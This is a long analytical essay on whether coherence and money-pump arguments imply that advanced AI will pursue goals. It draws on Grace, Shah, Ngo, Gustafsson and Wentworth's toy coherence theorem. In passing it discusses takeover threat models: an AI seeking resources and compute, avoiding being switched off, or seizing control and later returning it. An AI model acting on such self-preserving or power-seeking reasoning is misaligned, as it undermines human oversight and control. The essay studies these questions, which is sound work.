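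Grace also describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are odd but coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change, though its owner might have a reason to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. So people may push an AI to change even when its own preferences don't conflict, but they push it toward what they want, and toward coherence only to the extent that their own wishes are coherent.

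### Weak and strong goals

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He agreed that the argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but he disputed the earlier step from intelligence to caring about anything.

In response, Grace separated two ways of having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes, so that outcomes play some part in its decisions. An agent strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equates with maximizing expected utility. She then restated the argument:

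1. There will be superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, and so to have goals strongly.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

She asked Shah whether he objected to the second line but would accept the rest if that line held. He said this was basically right, and that he had wanted to draw attention to the step from intelligence to weak goals, a step he considered relatively weak.

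They also agreed that they knew little about how strong the force is. Grace pictured a scale from no goals to the most consistent pursuit of goals, with coherence pushing agents up it. In this picture, there is probably no push at the bottom. The push might become substantial as soon as an agent has any goals, or it might stay weak until the agent is close to the top. Shah accepted this description.

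So the result is narrower than the title of Grace's post suggests. Coherence pressure can strengthen an existing concern for outcomes, but it can't explain how that concern arises. The third line follows only because the definition of weak goals already mentions outcomes.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a machine that might stay near the bottom of her scale. It consists of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together could reliably tidy a house. It wouldn't look for new ways to tidy the house, and unless some of its reflexes led it to think about improving itself, nothing would push it to become more coherent.

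She also points out that we don't know how far up the scale an AI has to be before it's dangerous. A thermostat presumably isn't dangerous, while a system that rebuilds your house, buys research and sets up a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees presumably is. Many systems fall in between, including AIs that try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting demand and planning strategy but never consider taking over the world to do it. Even if the force toward coherence is real, it might not move such systems far enough up the scale to make them dangerous.

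### Utility and health points

Grace's reply depends on agents having actual preferences that are distinct from their behaviour. Ngo objected that nobody has explained what these are. Grace suggests that a feature of an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour again, and Ngo thinks it brings back Shah's original problem.

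Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about such games, for example that more points are always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they have health points, or that a doctor should try to give them as many as possible. Ngo thinks expected utility is clearly connected to real goals in a similar way, but that the mathematics makes us feel we understand the connection better than we do. He says he doesn't know what Grace's claim about weak goals means, rather than that it is false.

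Daniel Kokotajlo liked the analogy but drew the opposite lesson. He imagined a proof that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each a number of health points and subtract a similar number for similar injuries, perhaps five for a bullet in anyone's thigh. He thought such a proof would be a great advance, even if it took the idea of damage for granted.

Ngo agreed that health points could help doctors set priorities, much as utility helps economists. But he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, because the designer needs to know about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, which health points don't describe. Similarly, he thinks that understanding an AI's goals requires understanding its concepts, instincts and desires, and how each contributes to its thinking.

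Both seem right, but about different uses. If we already know that Assistant-Bot wants to save money and keeps losing it, we don't need a full theory of its mind to predict that it has a reason to change. But in Grace's example, we know this because she tells us. With a real system, we would have to find out what it wanted and whether those wants conflicted, and the theorems don't provide a way to do that.

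### Repairs that leave the conflict in place

An agent can also stop losing money without becoming generally coherent. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that a creature might adopt a simple fix for a particular money pump. For example, Assistant-Bot could adopt a rule against accepting a discount in the same week as an upgrade. It would no longer lose money at the gym, but it would still value morning classes inconsistently and might make the same mistake with a phone contract. The remaining conflict would lose it less money, so there would be less pressure to remove it. How much such rules reduce the pressure depends on the environment. An agent that meets many different money pumps would need many different rules, and at some point consistent values would be easier to maintain.

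An attempt at a general repair can fail too. Grace gives the example of an agent with these preferences, where = means that it is indifferent:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are now:

apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

It still prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and pears, and prefers pears to apples. The repair has changed its preferences, but they are still inconsistent. Grace suspects that failures like this are rarer than repairs that help, but says she doesn't know.

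### When optimized agents stay incoherent

Yudkowsky's prediction allows for some of these failures. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* claims only that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in a highly optimized agent. The agent could find any conflict simple enough for us to foresee, and would have reason to fix it if it did enough damage to be worth our notice.

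Smaller inconsistencies could remain. For example, an agent might give a theorem a 40% chance of being true, then think about a lemma that would help to prove it and give a 50% chance that both are true. It now gives the combination a higher chance than it gave the theorem alone, though it has learned nothing from outside. Arbital also allows for harmless conflicts, which wouldn't be worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove.

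The prediction also assumes that optimization was strong and general. Someone might instead create a powerful system by running known algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing the system from changing itself. Yudkowsky gave only a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence would have gone through strong, general optimization.

A follow-up to the Arbital article considers three more ways for an optimized agent to remain incoherent:

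- It meets a situation unlike any that shaped it. No process can test an agent everywhere, so it may behave incoherently somewhere new. But an agent shaped by a wide enough range of situations might come to calculate expected utility explicitly and keep doing so in new ones, where its utility function could be very hard to predict.
- Computing power is expensive enough that fixing the conflict isn't worthwhile. Some people have proposed making AI systems economize on computation for safety's sake. As computing gets cheaper, though, anyone who ignores this restriction gains a larger advantage.
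- Its makers want it to be incoherent. They might not know which moral theory is right, and so let an AI pick one at random for each decision. One of the parts representing these theories could then take its turn as an opportunity to rebuild the whole AI in its favour, or several could agree to merge.

In each case incoherence lasts only under certain conditions, which a capable agent or a competitor may have reason to change. I think this supports Grace's force somewhat over the long run. It gives much less support to a forecast about any particular system, because the system's makers may have the means and the motive to keep it as it is.

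### Is behaviour without goals too complicated to build?

Another argument is meant to supply the step from intelligence to goals that Grace leaves out. The co-author who corrected Shah's construction pointed out that most policies over histories would need an impossibly large table. An AI that we can build must therefore treat many different histories alike, and he thought this brings it closer to caring about states of the world.

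A complete table of the house-tidying robot's reflexes doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no fact about the house that they depend on. A robot that can picture a tidy house and plan how to achieve it could use a much smaller program.

This is a good argument against giant tables, but a program can be short without pursuing an outcome, like the one controlling Shah's randomly twitching robot. The argument also needs the premise that short programs that do well at many difficult tasks usually work by seeking outcomes. The co-author suspected something like this, and gave the analogy of an agent that understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be hard to build because the error would conflict with everything else it knew. Shah replied that this is a reason to expect consistent beliefs, which is different from having a goal.

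Even a system that plans may not pursue outcomes. Shah's example was Google Maps, which finds good routes but leaves people to drive them, and doesn't try to gain power. Kosoy objected that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own. She expects such a system to discover that resources and survival are useful. But knowing that they are useful isn't the same as wanting them. Her objection is a reason to think the system could find dangerous plans more easily, but it doesn't settle whether the system would carry them out.

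In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez also proposes a test based on simplicity, but he applies it to our predictions of a machine instead of the machine itself. In one version, a system has goals if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected utility maximizer. Program length depends on the programming language, but changing languages alters it by at most a fixed amount, so Fernandez thinks we would largely agree about which systems have goals.

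Fernandez also connects this to power-seeking. Suppose we wrote out in full the future that the twitching robot will cause, without mentioning its twitches, and told an agent to produce exactly that future. Fernandez says that if this were his goal, he would want more computing power to work out what to do and make sure nobody switched him off too soon. When we know a system's goal better than its behaviour, we can often best predict what it will do by imagining ourselves with that goal.

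None of this shows that capable AI systems will have goals. The proposal also counts a mouse as goal-directed, even though mice pose no risk of takeover. One commenter answered that the danger grows with the power of the optimizer we must assume to predict the system well.

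## What does avoiding money pumps require beyond not wasting resources?

To avoid money pumps, an agent has to stop paying for things it could have kept for free. It can do this in several ways without wanting anything new. Philosophers disagree about which of these ways are rational, but even on the strictest view, the agent ends up only with a consistent ranking of the things it already cared about.

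### What a money pump needs

The trader who led an agent around a circle of three fruits, taking a cent for each swap, needed several things to go right:

- The agent values what it pays with. If it has no use for cents, it loses nothing it cares about.
- The offers keep coming. If the trader leaves after one swap, the agent has paid a cent for a fruit it prefers.
- The agent doesn't foresee the later offers.
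- The agent doesn't care about the trading itself. If it enjoys haggling, three cents may be a fair price for the fun.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends these arguments in detail. He assumes that an agent that prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, however small, to get the one it prefers. Otherwise it could keep its circular preferences and avoid losing money by never paying for anything. He also requires the agent to know about all the offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't mean that your preferences are at fault.

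### Changing the ranking

The most direct fix is for the agent to change its preferences. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

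She could break the cycle by deciding that her sugar intake matters more and ranking one lump first, or that taste matters more and ranking three lumps first. Either way, she is weighing two things she cared about before she noticed the cycle.

A budget works the same way. Suppose a hospital wants to save as many lives as it can, and pays $50,000 for each life saved in one programme and $200,000 in another. Moving $200,000 from the expensive programme to the cheaper one saves four more people in the cheaper programme and one fewer in the other, a net gain of three lives. As more money moves, the cheaper programme runs out of easy cases and the cost of saving another life there rises. Suppose the two programmes' costs meet at $100,000 per life. The hospital then can't save more lives by moving money, and an observer can describe it as trading dollars for lives at $100,000 each.

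The hospital still values money only because it could help save someone else. More than one price per life may also fit the same choices. Suppose the administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

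We can't tell whether the hospital is wasting money until we know what it values. Suppose the cheap programme saves 70-year-olds, the expensive one saves 10-year-olds, and the hospital values a 10-year-old's life four times as much as a 70-year-old's. Moving $200,000 to the cheap programme would then save four 70-year-olds instead of one 10-year-old. The hospital considers that an even trade, so its original budget was consistent.

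A hospital would be inconsistent if it weighed children's lives against older people's at different rates in different decisions. Suppose it gives up eight older people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up two children to save four older people. Compared with making neither trade, it saves the same number of children and four fewer older people. Any single rate would have ruled out at least one of these decisions, but avoiding the loss gives the hospital no reason to favour one rate over another.

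### Looking ahead

An agent could keep its circular preferences and refuse the last trade. In the fruit pump, this would end the cycle but leave the agent with a banana and two cents poorer, even though it prefers the apple it started with.

The agent does better if it knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. It would accept the last trade, because it prefers an apple to a banana. Accepting the second trade would therefore mean ending up with an apple, while refusing would let it keep a cherry, which it prefers. So it accepts the first trade and refuses the second, having paid one cent for a fruit it prefers to the one it had. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, objects that the standard pump only works on an agent that treats each choice as the last it will ever make.

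Gustafsson agrees, but he describes another series of offers that foresight can't block. The agent again starts with an apple and knows what is coming:

1. It can pay one cent to keep the apple, and the trader will go away.
2. If it refuses, it can swap the apple for a banana.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the apple for a cherry.

The trading stops as soon as the agent accepts an offer. If it reached the third offer, it would accept, because it prefers cherries to apples. So at the second offer it is choosing between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between a banana and an apple minus one cent. It prefers the apple, so it pays the cent. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers, but it knows that it wouldn't refuse them all.

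An earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that uses a persistent trader to exploit agents who look ahead. Critics replied that such pumps assume the agent would go on trusting its own judgment even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption with a series of offers in which every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading. The agent only has to trust itself as long as it has chosen rationally so far. Gustafsson also shows that a longer series can make the agent pay more than $1,000,000 at the start, provided that adding a penny to each option doesn't change its preferences.

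This is a strong argument that circular preferences are irrational, but it isn't a forecast. Gustafsson thinks that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck, so one possible case is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, even if nobody is likely to face these offers. He adds that the argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know how likely those effects are.

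### Keeping to a plan

The agent could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. The philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) defended this approach, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A myopic chooser considers each decision separately, and a sophisticated chooser predicts its later decisions and adjusts its present one to them. A resolute chooser makes its later decisions fit the plan it adopted earlier, so it would keep the apple and pay nothing.

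Gustafsson thinks this seems plausible only until someone explains how the agent keeps to its plan, since it still prefers the cherry when the third offer arrives. He considers several explanations:

- The agent acts against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already reflects everything the agent cares about. The plan made sense as a way to avoid paying a cent, but by the third offer the alternative to following it is a cherry.
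- The agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. In that case it has given up its circular preferences to avoid exploitation, which suggests that they were irrational.
- The agent makes itself unable to accept. This is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and it might cost too much to be worth taking.
- The agent wants to be steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this desire belongs in its overall preferences with everything else, and that merely having made a plan gives it no reason to carry the plan out.

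A weaker rule is to follow a plan unless you prefer to break it. This rule doesn't help with the fruit, because the agent prefers the cherry. But it is close to the policy Thornley proposed for agents with preferential gaps. One such agent is the person who swaps the Fabergé egg and a dollar for the wedding album and then refuses the egg alone. On Gustafsson's reasoning, once the egg with the dollar is out of reach, it is no longer a reason to refuse the egg alone. This shows at most that the person may break the plan. They don't lose the dollar if they keep to it.

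Gustafsson's objections are also weaker when applied to machines. He doubts that a plan can make someone unable to deviate from it, partly because people who make plans still feel able to break them. But a program's designers could build in a rule against completing a losing series of trades, and the program wouldn't have to give anything up to adopt the rule when a trader turned up. The rule might still have drawbacks, since the simplest version, never trading at all, would also block good trades. Whether it is worth having depends on how often the program would meet money pumps compared with bargains.

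### Distinguishing outcomes more finely

The agent might say that having an apple minus a cent is a different and worse outcome when it could have kept the apple for free. It could then refuse the trader's first offer without changing how it ranks the fruits. As Maurice's case showed, an agent that can divide outcomes without limit can justify any series of choices. Gustafsson therefore adopts a limit close to Broome's, under which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

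He then argues that rationality does require an agent not to care whether it has been money-pumped. When the trader in the original pump makes the last offer, the agent can no longer keep its apple for free. Refusing the offer for that reason would be like sitting through a bad film because you've paid for the ticket. He thinks the same applies to the offer to pay one cent at the start, because the agent already knows it won't keep the apple for free.

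Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond formal decision theory, which puts no limits on what an agent may care about. So the strongest case for money pumps depends partly on a view about what it is reasonable to care about, and an AI might not conform to that view. If it cares how it got its apple, or likes trading, what looks like a loss to us may not be a loss by its own standards.

### Losses and missed gains

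Under Gustafsson's argument, it is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free, but not necessarily to pass up a certain gain. Suppose a trader offers you $1, then offers to replace it with $2, then $3, and so on forever. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay an extra dollar. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Anyone who prefers more money to less will therefore pass up a certain gain whatever they do, so if passing one up were irrational, preferring more money to less would be too.

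Avoiding exploitation doesn't require an agent to take every available gain. A hospital with a fixed budget has a best way to spend it, and a reason to look for that way, only because the hospital aims to save lives.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep a greenhouse from freezing this winter. It needs 100 litres of fuel and has 150. If it lost 30 litres in a money pump, the greenhouse would still stay warm. The machine would have little reason to fix its preferences, and coherence would give it no reason to collect another 1,000 litres. It would have a reason to store more if the winter might be unusually cold or someone might steal the fuel. But that reason would come from its goal and its uncertainty about how much fuel it will need, and a machine with a few inconsistent preferences could have the same reason.

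### Why the argument needs a resource

The reviewer who found it misleading to say that all behaviour maximizes expected utility later wrote an essay about the role of resources in these arguments. Suppose someone spends $3 trading an anchovy pizza for pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy again. Either they have no utility function over toppings, or they don't always prefer having more money and the same pizza.

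The argument is informative because it uses money, and more money is better, other things being equal, and amounts of it add up. The reviewer calls such a resource a "measuring stick of utility". If someone will spend money to get one topping instead of another, we can say they prefer the first, and then check whether all their spending fits a single ranking.

It is hard to identify such resources when we don't already know what they are. The essay asks what program we could run on a simulated world with strange physics to find everything in it that counts as a resource. One reader suggested looking for anything that an agent can exchange for other things it cares about, and more of which is never worse. This definition allows an extra dollar to be worth less to a rich agent than to a poor one. But another reader noted that fuel in an enemy's hands makes an agent worse off. So we would need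 to know which resources the agent controls, and to know that, we would first have to define the agent.

The essay defends its focus on money and energy by arguing that they are useful for a wide range of goals. A system that throws them away probably won't be very effective at steering the world, so we have less reason to worry about it. The reviewer calls this argument intuitive rather than mathematical. It seems a sensible way to decide which systems to study, but it assumes that the agents we care about want resources, so it can't show that coherence makes them want them.

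Shah agreed that coherence arguments are informative if we specify the resources and assume the agent has no preferences about how it uses them. He thought this would often be easy for a particular system, such as a bacterium swimming in search of food.

### How hard would an AI try to avoid exploitation?

Bales doubts that capable AI systems will avoid every money pump, noting that successful organizations tolerate similar weaknesses. Suppose a company has three board members. Alice ranks Z above X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z above X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles do little harm or because voting has other benefits.

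To money-pump an AI, someone would have to know its preferences and have something to trade. If its circular preferences concern a rare mineral, people who can't get the mineral can't exploit them. People can also use fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market to take advantage of an AI whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Developers might therefore protect an AI better by teaching it more about finance than by removing its last few inconsistencies.

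An AI might not want to make its successors consistent either. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is helping to train a new system. To be consistent, the new system must lack at least one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C. The new system would then pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

Bales thinks a weaker prediction is more plausible, namely that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. He also suggests that learning about their goals may tell us more than the expected utility model does.

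### Efficiency as a step toward effective pursuit

The best reply is that using resources efficiently is part of pursuing ends effectively. The hospital saves more lives after it fixes its budget. An AI that stops trading in circles has more money and computing power left for whatever it is trying to do. If its aims are dangerous, becoming more coherent could make it more dangerous without changing those aims. This reply supports Grace's claim that coherent agents waste less, and it seems right for agents that already have ends.

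Greater efficiency may also give an agent more reason to acquire resources, or less, depending on what the agent wants. Another million dollars spent on the hospital's expensive programme would have saved five people. At the new price of $100,000 per life, the same money saves about ten, so the hospital now has more to gain from a larger budget. But if the greenhouse machine learns to prevent frost with 60 litres of fuel instead of 100, it has less reason than before to look for fuel.

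## What follows if an agent cares only about how the world ends up?

If an agent cares only about how the world ends up, coherence rules out some behaviour. Shah's proof works because a utility function over histories can reward an agent for each thing it does. A utility function over world states can't do this unless those states include a record of the agent's actions. This makes it possible to prove small theorems about how a coherent agent could behave, but they assume that the agent cares about states, which needs separate support.

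### A world that keeps no record

The robot arm in the earlier example acts twice, twitching and then keeping still. Suppose it springs back after each twitch and leaves no other trace. All four possible sequences of actions then end in the same world state, so a utility function over final states must assign them all the same utility. Every sequence is therefore optimal, including the one the arm followed.

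Now suppose a pen on the arm marks a strip of paper at every twitch and leaves a gap each time the arm stays still. The four runs end with four different strips. If we assign 1 to the strip with a mark followed by a gap and 0 to the others, the arm again perfectly maximizes a strange function. For this reason, one of Shah's readers suggested considering only environments whose states contain no record of the agent's actions, where the reader didn't think Shah's construction would work.

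### A robot that stays where it is

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result about agents of this kind. John Wentworth also wrote the essay on money and energy as measuring sticks of utility. The theorem concerns a deterministic decision process, which works as follows:

- Time runs in steps up to a final time T, and the world is in one state at each step.
- The agent sees the whole state and chooses an action, which can depend on the state and the time.
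- The state and the action together fix the next state, so nothing happens by chance.
- The agent values only the state at time T and gets no reward earlier.

If every final state has the same value, the problem is trivial, because every policy is optimal.

Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the study. At each step it can go to any room or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. For staying in the kitchen to be optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall and the study. The same reasoning applies when the robot stays in the hall or the study. All three rooms must therefore have the same value, so the policy is optimal only for a robot that doesn't care where it ends up.

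If one choice changes, so that the robot moves to the hall whenever it is in the study, the kitchen and the hall must still have equal value, but the study can be worth less. This policy is optimal if the kitchen and the hall are each worth 1 and the study is worth 0, and an observer could describe the robot as wanting to be anywhere except the study.

The general result is that some policies aren't optimal for any values over final states except uniform ones. These are exactly the policies whose choices conflict in a way that links all the final states together. To prove it, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the highest value among the states the agent can reach from it in one step:

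V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ reachable from S

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose the agent can move to A or B from either of two states, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. Picking A requires A to be worth at least as much as B, and picking B requires the reverse, so A and B have equal value. If the policy leads from A to the final state X, and from B to the final state Y, then X and Y must have equal value too. Another pair of choices like this might require Y and Z to have equal value, which makes X and Z equal. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if the agent values them all equally.

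For the other direction, suppose the equations leave the final states in two or more groups, such as the kitchen and hall in one and the study in another. The policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would force the groups to have equal values and so merge them. We can therefore order the groups from worst to best in a way that fits the policy's choices, and use each group's position as its value. The policy is optimal for those values, which aren't uniform.

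This proof doesn't involve a trader, so Wentworth and Lorell use it to answer the objection that people won't bother to money-pump an AI. A robot that prefers the kitchen but stays in the study misses a free chance to get what it wants, even if nobody ever offers it a bad deal.

The theorem requires us to know what the agent would do from every state. If we only see the robot start in the kitchen and stay there, we can say it wants to be in the kitchen. We would have to put it in the other rooms to find the conflict.

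The result also holds approximately. If a policy only has to come close to the best possible value, conflicting choices between two states show only that their values are close, not that they are equal. But the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, because the agent might then act to store information for later. Real agents can almost never see the whole state, which is one reason the title includes the word "toy".

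### Stored values that have to agree

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) applies the same calculation to agents that store values and use them to make decisions. A cache stores a program's results so that the program doesn't have to calculate them again. Suppose a program caches the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If three entries in a row are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without looking at the rest of the cache.

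His main example is a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player chooses one of these operations:

- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. The player scores points only for the final number. If each number is worth its own value in points, holding 97 with one turn left is worth 99 points, because the player can add 2.

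From 23, the player can get to 23, 25, 22 or 70. The stored value of 23 at one turn must therefore equal the highest stored value among those four numbers at the next turn. Suppose those values are 40, 60, 30 and 80. Then 23 must have a value of 80, and if the cache has 50 instead, the entries conflict. We can detect the conflict without knowing how many points any final number earns. These conditions, called Bellman equations, depend on the rules of the environment and are the same for every final goal.

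Wentworth concludes that an agent whose stored values break these conditions doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because a wrong entry might not affect any choice. For example, doubling all the values stored for a single turn would break the conditions without changing how the moves rank. Still, wrong entries often change choices. Wentworth thinks people learn to value many things as means to their ends, and that an idea like "spreading the word about this is very important" can get a high value without serving anything a person ultimately wants.

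He then drops the stored values and considers choices alone. Suppose an agent always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, even though it could keep what it has. If it chooses at random between equally good options, then always making these trades means it strictly prefers each food it gets to the one it gives up, and no values can fit that cycle. If it can break ties however it likes, the three foods must have equal value to it, but it can still care about other things. An agent's choices imply the complete indifference that Ngo described only if they contain enough cycles to connect all the options.

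### Why the reward has to come later

The theorem no longer holds if the agent can get rewards along the way. If the robot loses one point for every move, staying in the same room is a good policy. In the number game, we could justify the value of 50 for 23 by deducting 30 points for moving to 70 and 10 points for moving to 25, so that the player could get at most 50 from 23. Shah showed that we can make any policy optimal if we have enough freedom to choose rewards for individual steps.

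Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. With the right arrangement of charges, we can produce any field, but in the empty space between charges only some fields are possible. Coherence similarly restricts what an agent does before anything it directly cares about happens. A reader asked whether the agent could also care about the state at some fixed time before the end. The reply was that it could, as long as there are still many steps with no reward.

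Wentworth concludes from this that if a system's choices conflict, any utility function that fits them must be mostly about things close to the system in space or time. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans must therefore behave, at least approximately, as if it maximizes a utility function over things far away. In a comment under the theorem, he says he has moved from his earlier focus on resources to an approach that needs only a notion of distance in space and time. He still thinks people will train AI systems to use resources efficiently, since we care about resources and can measure their use.

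The same reader who questioned this approach argued that any system could count as optimizing something far away, because we could look at its long-term effects and choose a utility function that favours exactly those. This works for a single run, such as one where the robot starts in the kitchen and stays there, but not for the robot's whole policy. A utility function fits what the robot does in all three rooms only if it gives every outcome the same value.

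### Paths that never meet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out another case in which the theorem doesn't constrain the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent always starts in the same state and only one path leads to each final state. Then we can explain any path by saying that the agent wanted to reach the state at the end.

Another reader illustrated this with a building that has a front door and a side door, each leading to prize room A or prize room B. An agent that picks A from the front and B from the side can't value one room more than the other. But if the final state includes which door the agent used, there are four final states instead of two. The agent may value going straight ahead, which takes it to A from the front door and to B from the side door. This is Maurice's defence again, with the record of the agent's route stored in the state of the world.

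In principle, the physical world may keep such a record of everything. Byrnes imagines someone who prefers never to use their little finger. Because the laws of physics preserve information, we could restate this as an extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on January 1, 2050. He considers this a technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same end.

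He gives the example of an agent that cares about what a history ledger contains in 2050. If the agent can hack the ledger, it can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then change the entries. If nobody can ever alter the ledger, caring about its contents is a way of caring about history.

The point also applies to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat the text so far as the state, two different texts can never become the same, because each keeps everything that came before. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* concluded that every language model counts as coherent in this setting, which they found unsatisfying. For a more informative test, we would need to define states by something outside the text, such as the contents of the files a model is editing.

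### The restaurant customer

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, shows how easily we assume that someone cares about the final outcome. Yudkowsky's restaurant customer, who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another, is wasting money if they care about which pizza they end up eating. But the customer may have no preference about pizza and enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. In that case, the dollar they spend on a hundred exchanges isn't wasted, because it buys them a lot of entertainment.

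Byrnes calls an agent's preferences consequentialist if they concern the state of the world after it finishes a course of action, and especially long afterwards. Other preferences can also depend on what happens during the course of action. One reader objected that a running waiter and a laughing customer are also a future state. They are in the future when the customer orders, but they don't count under Byrnes's definition because they are part of the customer's course of action. Byrnes adds that a consequentialist can care about more than one date, such as the state of the universe in both the year 3000 and the year 4000.

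Economists use the word "consequentialism" more broadly. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) applies it to the usual practice of assigning utilities to terminal histories, which are complete sequences of moves in a game. A player could be a consequentialist in that sense and still care about which moves led to the final outcome.

Byrnes's distinction affects what we can conclude from the toy theorem. Commenting on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, he describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to always act with honour. Suppose Bob takes an extra job to pay off his debt when he can, but stays in debt when the only alternative is to swindle a friend. If final states record only whether he is in debt, his choices conflict, and the theorem requires both states to have the same value. The conflict shows that Bob doesn't care only about his final debt. He isn't confused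 or doing badly by his own standards.

### Between states and histories

Byrnes's main example of a preference that isn't consequentialist is wanting humans to remain in control. An AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over now and hand power back later. If this led to the same final state as never taking over, a ranking of states in the distant future couldn't express the objection to it. Such a ranking similarly can't capture what the writer who wants a reader every year or the musician who wants to play a whole song cares about. So utility functions over final states leave out much of what people want. Utility functions over histories can include it, but every possible behaviour is consistent with some function of that kind.

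In one of several intermediate cases, an agent receives a reward at each step that depends on the current state, and tries to get the highest total. How much behaviour this rules out depends on whether the rewards can change over time. If they can, a traveller might value San Jose most on Monday, Berkeley on Tuesday and San Francisco on Wednesday, which would make a round trip optimal. One of Shah's readers proposed that time spent in a given state should always be worth the same amount. The traveller would then do best to stay in whichever city is worth most, and paying to go in a circle would be a mistake.

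Functions that assign a value to each state regardless of history exclude some ordinary preferences. Suppose you have a fourteen-day holiday and want to spend seven days by the sea and seven in the mountains. If a day by the sea is worth more than a day in the mountains, you should spend all fourteen days by the sea. If the two are worth the same, every split is equally good. To prefer an even split, you have to care how many days you have already spent in each place, which means caring about your history or including a record of it in the state.

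Utility could also depend on only a few features of a history. A robot that acts 20 times, with two options each time, has 2^20 possible sequences of actions, or about a million. A utility function over those sequences can give each one a different value. If utility depends only on whether the room ends up tidy, whether anything breaks and whether people are ever locked out, it can take at most eight values, one for each combination of those features. The robot can then care about the order of its actions only when the order affects one of the three features.

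Functions like these can express a preference for humans to stay in control, because whether humans ever lost control is a feature of a history. But someone has to choose which features to include, and each new feature can make more behaviour coherent. For example, if we include how many times the robot moves between rooms, its policy of staying put becomes optimal again. Shah thought that even restricting the functions to world states would require a similar choice.

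Another possibility is to require a simple utility function. A commenter on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* suggests that utility theory makes a real prediction only if it includes the claim that simple utility functions will explain the behaviour of highly capable agents. The commenter doubts that the usual coherence arguments support that claim, and isn't sure whether a modified version could.

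### What would justify the assumption?

A reader objected that the toy theorem begs the question. Coherence arguments usually start with an agent's preferences and try to derive a utility function, but here the agent has values over final states from the beginning. Wentworth replied that he starts there because he wants to describe what it means to optimize something far away. We can then use the theorem to check whether a given policy fits that description. This is a reasonable use, but it gives us no reason to expect an AI to fit the description.

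A review of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* defends a weaker assumption, that agents will try not to undermine their own goals. The reviewer adds that what counts as undermining them depends on the environment and on what the goals are about. For example, Bob would be undermining his goals if he cared only about getting out of debt, but that isn't all he cares about.

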